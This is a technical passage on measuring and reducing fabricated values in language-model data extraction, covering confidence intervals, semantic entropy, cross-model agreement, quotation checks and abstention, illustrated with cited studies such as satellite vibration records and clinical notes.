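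A model that returns null for every field has a fabrication rate of 0%. In the 1,000-field test, its accuracy of only 10% would reveal the problem, but on a form with mostly empty fields its accuracy would be high. The schemas for US income tax returns in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark have more than 1,300 fields, many of them for optional schedules that a taxpayer may not have filed. If 90% of the fields on a return are blank, a model that always answers null is 90% accurate.

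The remedy is to include fields that have values and report the results for them separately. Somil and colleagues report the share of absent fields that the model leaves blank and the shares of clear and hard-to-read fields that it attempts. A careful model leaves absent fields blank and attempts nearly all the clear ones. If it also skips clear fields, leaving absent ones blank isn't evidence of good judgment. Usman's tickets with transcripts serve the same purpose.

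Somil and colleagues also sort fabrications by severity, with invented medications in the most serious group and invented administrative details in the least serious. Two models with the same fabrication rate can pose very different risks to a patient.

### Small samples

Absent fields are often a small part of a test, so the fabrication rate is less certain than the accuracy. The Wilson interval, which Usman uses, works even when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ fields, its limits are

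$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. In the 1,000-field test, the interval for accuracy is 92% to 95%, but the interval for the fabrication rate is 31% to 50%, because it rests on only 100 fields.

If a model invents nothing, the upper limit simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$. With 40 absent fields, the limit is 9%, so a model with a perfect score may still invent a value for about one absent field in eleven. Lowering the limit to 1% requires about 380 absent fields with no fabrications.

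The formula assumes that the fields are independent, but they often aren't, because one misunderstood letter can lead to several invented dates. Running the same letter 100 times at temperature zero adds almost no information about other letters. A bootstrap can account for this dependence by drawing whole documents at random, with replacement, and recalculating the rate for each sample. *Bundesrecht* resamples whole citations 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

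### What a report of fabrication should state

At a minimum, a report should give:

- the number of absent fields, how many of them the model filled, and a confidence interval that allows for several fields from one document;
- how the testers established that the fields were absent, and whether misplaced, calculated or true but unsupported values count as fabrications;
- the omission rate and accuracy on present fields from the same test;
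- the share of invalid outputs and how the scoring treated them;
- the model version, the temperature, the prompt and schema, whether the decoder enforced the schema, and whether every field allowed null.

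## Detecting and preventing fabricated values when the output does not vary

A second run at zero temperature can show that a value is repeatable, but not that the document supports it.

In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues had two models read Chinese records of vibration tests on a satellite's solar panels and fill in 76 fields at temperature zero. One field was the abort limit, the vibration level at which a test stops automatically. The records give no number for it, so the correct output was null. But they limit the panels' response to 65 g (65 times the acceleration of gravity), and Qwen-plus entered that as the abort limit for all five versions of the records. When Wu and colleagues repeated the extraction on four versions, it entered 65 g every time. The measurement files show abort lines at 81.83 g and 129.69 g.

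In the repeat, Qwen-plus changed its answer in one or two of the 76 fields, including the order in which the engineers tested the axes, which it had got wrong in three versions. Fields that change between runs need checking, although stable fields can also be wrong.

In *VERDICT*, Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between repeatability and correctness in software that reads drawings of molecules. They redrew each program's answer and had the program read the new drawing. One program, DECIMER, gave the same molecule both times for 92.2% of images, although it had read only 37.6% of the originals correctly.

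### Sampling and comparing meanings

Sampling at a higher temperature gives more information, because a model that is nearly undecided will give different answers. Semantic entropy measures that disagreement. The software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$. If all the samples mean the same thing, $H$ is 0. It rises as the samples spread over more groups.

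Suppose a hospital samples the clinic note ten times at T = 1. For the visit date, the model writes "2025-03-14" six times and "14 March 2025" four times. These are the same date, so they form one group and the entropy is 0. Comparing only the text would have given an entropy of 0.67 and wrongly flagged the field. For the admission date, the model writes 10 March four times, null three times, 12 March twice and 8 March once. The entropy is 1.28, so the hospital can send that field to a clerk.

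Repeated sampling works less well if the model strongly prefers one wrong value. Suppose the only plausible candidate for the admission date is the visit date, 14 March, and its logit is 3 higher than that of null. At T = 0.5, the model writes 14 March 99.75% of the time, so the probability that 15 samples all give that date is 96%. At T = 1, the probability is 48%. If the logit difference were 0.4 instead, the probability at T = 0.5 would be only 0.4%.

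### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that models repeat across samples. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They treated two answers as meaning the same if each entailed the other.

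The detection methods were scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a method gives every answer a suspicion score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. For example, suppose the suspicion score is entropy, and two right answers have entropies of 0 and 0.3 while two wrong ones have 1.28 and 0. The wrong answer with 1.28 scores higher than both right answers, while the one with 0 ties with one and scores lower than the other. That gives 2.5 out of 4 pairs, or an AUROC of 0.625.

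The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. Tan and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, to recognize errors from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
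| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Much of this drop follows from the definition of self-consistent errors as those on which the samples agree. The other methods also did worse on these errors, which is more informative because those methods don't measure agreement. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than small ones, but about as many self-consistent errors.

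The second model helps because models tend to make different self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. Adding the second model's hidden states to the probe raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08. The probe requires labeled examples for training. It also requires access to a model's internals, so the developer must be able to run the second model.

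These tests used trivia and science questions without a source document. In extraction, models may share more errors because they all receive the same plausible but wrong visit date. But a developer can also compare each value with the document.

Token probability has also failed as a check in extraction. *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) looked for a minimum probability that would separate right values from wrong ones when extracting names and other details from legal documents. No threshold worked, because some correct values had very low probabilities and some wrong ones had high probabilities.

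### Comparing different models

A developer can compare two models' outputs without access to their internals. In the vibration tests, Qwen-plus gave an abort limit of 65 g, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash returned null. Each model gave the same answer when run again, but comparing the two exposed the fabricated value.

Guan and colleagues measured how well agreement works with four programs that read molecules. The number of programs that agreed had an AUROC of 0.916 for telling right readings from wrong ones. Voting barely improved accuracy when the system had to answer for every image, with 74.5% correct compared with 70.7% for the best single program. It helped much more when the system could decline:

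| Programs that must agree | Images answered | Correct, of those answered |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 100% | 74.5% |
| At least 2 | 81.7% | 88.8% |
| At least 3 | 52.1% | 98.5% |
| All 4 | 22.4% | 98.3% |

Requiring three programs to agree removed nearly all the errors but left almost half the images without an answer. Programs could also agree on a wrong answer. When Guan and colleagues tried a looser rule for matching outputs, the programs agreed on 2,193 more labels, none of which represented a complete molecule.

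### Looking for a value in the document

The following table shows how three checks against the source handle errors in the clinic note example:

| Error | Search for the value | Quotation verified by code | Second model judges the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented admission date, 10 March | Caught | Caught | Usually caught |
| Visit date, 14 March, in the admission field | Missed | Missed, unless the code also checks the quotation's wording | Often caught |
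| Null for the visit date | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the model searches the note for a date |

Searching the source text for each value takes the least computation of the three methods. The software in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* extracts data at temperature zero, then searches the source paper for every extracted number. For a solar cell efficiency of 21.3%, it accepts 21.3, 21.30, 21% or 0.213. For 0.548 volts, it accepts 548, the same voltage in millivolts. If it finds none of the accepted forms, it deletes the value.

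Each additional form of a value that the check accepts prevents some false rejections but lets more errors through. For example, if the check accepts rounded values and a paper gives an efficiency of only 21%, an invented 21.3% passes. Short numbers can also match by chance. If the search matches digits inside longer numbers, the 5 in a dose of 5 mg would match the "2025" in the clinic note.

Searching the source for each extracted value also misses values placed in the wrong field, which is a bigger gap. Guan and colleagues used a language model to extract chemical data from articles, then searched the articles for all 235 extracted numbers. They found 216 word for word, another 15 under the wrong field name, and no unsupported numbers. A plain search would have passed all 15 misplaced values because they appear in the articles.

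Searching near a label helps with this. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which describes checks for business documents, looks for an amount close to words such as "Total:" or "Amount Due:". It also tests whether the items on an invoice add up to the subtotal. The perovskite software has a similar test based on physics, because a solar cell's efficiency follows from three other measurements:

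$$\text{efficiency (\%)} = \frac{\text{current density} \times \text{voltage} \times \text{fill factor}}{100}$$

With a current density of 24.0 mA/cm², a voltage of 1.10 V and a fill factor of 80%, the efficiency should be 21.1%. If the model takes a voltage of 1.15 V from another cell in the same paper, the formula gives 22.1%. The software discards entries whose extracted and calculated efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points, so it would reject this one, even though every number occurs in the paper.

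In the finished database, 99.6% of entries extracted by the model satisfy the formula, compared with 82.2% of those that people entered by hand. The software had already removed most of the model's entries that failed, so the difference doesn't show that the model reads papers better. Clinic notes also contain few relationships this precise. An admission date of 10 March, for example, passes a test that the admission comes before the visit, even if the model invented the date.

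A faulty search can reject correct output. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a filter for short clinical alerts that rejects text containing too many numbers absent from the patient data. The first version would have rejected both example alerts, though all their numbers were legitimate, because it treated digits inside a patient's reference code as medical claims and didn't recognize the alert threshold as supplied data. Boulanger concludes that a high rejection rate means little without measuring how many of the rejections are wrong.

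Free text is harder to search for than numbers. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, verifies citations by looking for the reference or, failing that, its number and year. According to the paper, checking free-text fields automatically is much harder because it would require another language model, which might also hallucinate.

### Requiring a quotation

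A developer can ask the model to support each value with an exact quotation, then use code to confirm that the quotation is in the document and contains the value. An invented admission date of 10 March should fail this check, because that date does not appear in the clinic note.

Wu and colleagues tested this on the same 76 fields. Just asking for quotations made Qwen-plus leave the abort limit empty in three of the five versions. In the other two, it entered 65 g and quoted a real sentence containing that number. Code that compared the number and unit with the quotation accepted the value, but a stricter rule requiring the quotation to mention aborting rejected it.

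With these stricter rules, precision was 100% in nine of ten tests and 99.5% in the other. Wu and colleagues finalized the rules after looking at the models' errors, so the results would probably be worse on new records. Of the 61 fields that the code set to null under these rules, 53 had been correct, and most of those had shortened or incomplete quotations. In the worst case, recall fell from 100% to 89.3%.

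Larger projects also report failed checks that have little to do with invention. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals and found 90.12% of them word for word in the source text. About 246,000 of the quotations came from a part of the database that the check didn't search, so they couldn't match even if they were genuine.

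Approximate matching accepts quotations that differ slightly from the source. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) accepted quotations that were at least 80% similar to the text of the paper and flagged 7.7% of extracted facts. When passages about tables and figures were excluded, the rate was 1.4%. But similarity is a poor test for numbers. "Seen in clinic 10 March 2025" is 96% similar to the sentence in the clinic note, so it would pass despite having the wrong date. A safer rule allows small differences in the words but requires the digits to match exactly.

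### Asking a model whether the passage supports the value

Code can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but a person or a model still has to judge whether it is relevant. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B with greedy decoding to extract six symptoms and family history of colorectal cancer from 578 clinical notes. For each positive finding, code compared the quotation with the note, and then the model judged whether it supported that finding in that patient. If either check failed, the model reconsidered the finding, for up to five rounds.

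In one case, the model reported abdominal pain but cited a genuine quotation about rectal bleeding as evidence. Of the 367 findings that the system sent back, 222 failed the check on meaning, while only 8 had a quotation that the code couldn't trace to the note at all. Another 46 had quotations that matched weakly, and 13 had no usable evidence. For these notes, quotation checks alone would have missed most of the unsupported findings.

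The whole procedure raised precision from 76.4% to 84.9%, while recall barely changed, from 70.5% to 70.2%. It corrected 98 wrong labels but made 35 right ones wrong. Recall held up partly because the system also checked negative findings by searching the note for the symptom and related terms. The reference labels came from a single clinician at one hospital system, so some apparent errors may be matters of judgment.

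How well a second model catches errors depends on which model does the checking. When Wu and colleagues had their two models check each other, DeepSeek caught 5 of Qwen-plus's 7 errors and flagged no correct fields. Qwen-plus caught neither of DeepSeek's 2 errors and flagged 13 correct fields. For three versions of the records, its feedback called for the 65 g abort limit that it had entered in its own extraction. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) reports a similar problem in small models, which filled in fields that the documents lacked and then did not flag the invented values when prompted to validate them.

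Judges are also poor at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models did little better than chance at detecting what AI-written clinical notes had left out. It attributes this to the question "is anything missing?", which gives the model no text to check. Performance recovered when the judge had a list of specific facts and had to give a verdict on each. In extraction, the schema already supplies such a list, so a developer can ask the judge, for every null, whether the note gives that value.

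### Making it easier to leave a field empty

Preventing fabrication starts with allowing null in every field that a document might lack, although some models ignore a legal escape value. Developers can also add a status field before the value:

```json
{"admission_status": "not_stated", "admission_date": null}
```

When the status comes before the date, greedy decoding first chooses between "stated" and "not_stated" instead of between null and an opening token that many dates share. Choosing "not_stated" should then make null more probable for the date, and code can delete any date that still follows it. But if the model chooses "stated" by mistake, it is more likely to invent a date.

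A developer can separate the steps completely by first asking whether the note gives an admission date and extracting one only if the answer is yes. This adds a model call and can discard correct values. In the earlier test of 1,000 fields, the model got 880 of 900 present fields right and invented values for 40 of 100 absent ones. Suppose the model answers the first question correctly for 95% of present fields and 80% of absent ones, and these mistakes are independent of its extraction mistakes. The check would prevent 32 of the 40 inventions but discard 44 of the 880 correct values. If half the fields were absent, it would prevent 160 inventions and discard about 24 correct values. The same model might make the same mistake in both steps, and the check would then prevent fewer inventions.

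Instructions to decline have a similar drawback. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, told GPT-4o-mini to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. On 50 questions, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 38% to 0%, but the model also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered. Hintsanen also tested a filter that combined agreement among three samples, stability when the question was reworded, and overlap with the source's wording. The filter blocked none of the answerable questions, but when two sources contradicted each other, it let 70% of the answers through because the model picked one source and kept repeating its answer. The test was small and used models that are now old.

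Developers can also train a model to abstain, or train a separate model, called a selector, to decide which answers to release. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tests both approaches with Qwen3-14B on factual questions. Rewarding the model for correct answers and penalizing errors produced no consistent improvement. The selector did better than a filter based on the original model's confidence. On TriviaQA, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. But on a second set of questions not used in its training, it scored worse than a system that always abstains. A hospital that trains a selector on discharge letters would therefore need to retest it before using it on clinic notes.

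### Copying text and using code

A model can't invent a value if the software accepts only text copied from the document. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system that answers questions about research, prompts the model to return exact passages, or an empty list if a document contains nothing relevant. For the clinic note, the model would return "14 March 2025" for the visit date and an empty list for the admission date. Code would then confirm that the text is in the note and convert the date to the standard format.

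Telling the model to copy values from the document isn't enough by itself, since the model still generates the text and can change it. Either the code has to reject any value that doesn't match the document, or the model has to return a position in the document from which the code takes the text. Even then, the model can put the visit date in the admission field. Requiring copied text also rules out calculated values, such as a total daily dose of 1,500 mg, unless code calculates them from the copied values.

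If the data are already structured, the model doesn't have to write them. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang tested a travel assistant that receives a list of flights from a search service and presents it to the user. In 200 trials, the model corrupted 11% to 13% of the table cells when it rewrote the list, whether as a formatted table, as JSON or in an enforced schema. It changed times, shortened names and dropped rows. When code sent the data directly to the user's screen, all the values were correct because the model didn't rewrite them, and the response arrived 3.8 times as fast as when the model wrote a formatted table.

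In a follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, Hoang (2026) tested conversations in which users narrowed down the results, for example by asking for afternoon departures only. The study compared two ways of using Gemini 2.5 Flash at a temperature of 0.1. In one, the model filtered and rewrote the table itself. In the other, it only translated each request into settings for a filtering program. The model got 45.7% of responses completely right when it rewrote the table, compared with 92.3% when it used the program. A single wrong cell or missing row made a response count as wrong.

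Most of the failures were due to the size of the table. In tests with six flight routes, the model that rewrote the table was right 83% of the time when the original table had 5 rows and 6% of the time when it had 100. The filtering program made no errors at any size. In the full conversations, its mistakes came largely from requests the model had translated wrongly, which made the program select the wrong set of real flights.

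A hospital's admissions system probably already stores the date of every admission, so code can look it up there and the model doesn't have to find it in a note that may not mention it. The hospital should then label the date as coming from the admissions system, not the note. Code can't replace the model for information that exists only in free text.

### Fewer inventions, more omissions

Most of these methods reduce fabrication partly by leaving more fields empty. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong value does compared with a missing one. Wu and colleagues' quotation rules removed 8 wrong values and 53 correct ones, so they are worthwhile only if a wrong value does more than 53/8, or about 6.6, times as much harm as a missing one. A wrong drug dose could easily be that much more harmful than an empty field, but a wrong clinic room number probably wouldn't be.

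Developers can recover some of the lost values. Wu and colleagues accepted shortened quotations if every fragment appeared in the records in the right order. For other failures in important fields, they asked the same model again for only those fields, giving it only the relevant part of the records. Like any retry, this second request has to let the model return null.

They also compared three rules for combining the quotation check with a second model. To test each rule, they added 16 errors to important fields, one at a time, and counted how many got through. They also counted how many of 23 correctly completed forms each rule stopped.

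| Rule for accepting a field | Added errors that got through | Correct forms stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either check passes | 2 of 16 | 0 of 23 |
| The two models agree | 0 of 16 | 0 of 23 |
| Neither check fails | 0 of 16 | 4 of 23 |

The quotation check missed two errors, both omissions. In one, the form left out a test axis, and in the other, it left out one of two aborted runs. The check passed because the quotations for the remaining items were genuine. Only comparison with the second model's output showed that something was missing. That comparison caught every error in this sample, but the sample is small and comes from a single test campaign, so it might not catch every error elsewhere.

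Trying to recover omitted values can reintroduce false ones. Hooman and colleagues rechecked 571 negative findings that the model had been uncertain about, only 53 of which were wrong. The recheck recovered 5 of the 53 but added 35 false positives. Precision fell from 84.9% to 80.2%, while recall rose only from 70.2% to 70.9%.

Human review avoids some of this trade-off because a person can return to the note and find the right value. The amount of work depends on how many fields the software sends for review. Hooman and colleagues' system flagged only 61 of 4,033 findings (1.5%), but its precision and recall imply about 300 errors in the final output. Even perfect reviewers would have corrected at most a fifth of those errors by checking only the flagged findings. To find unflagged errors and estimate how common they are, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the fields that passed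 every test, including the nulls.
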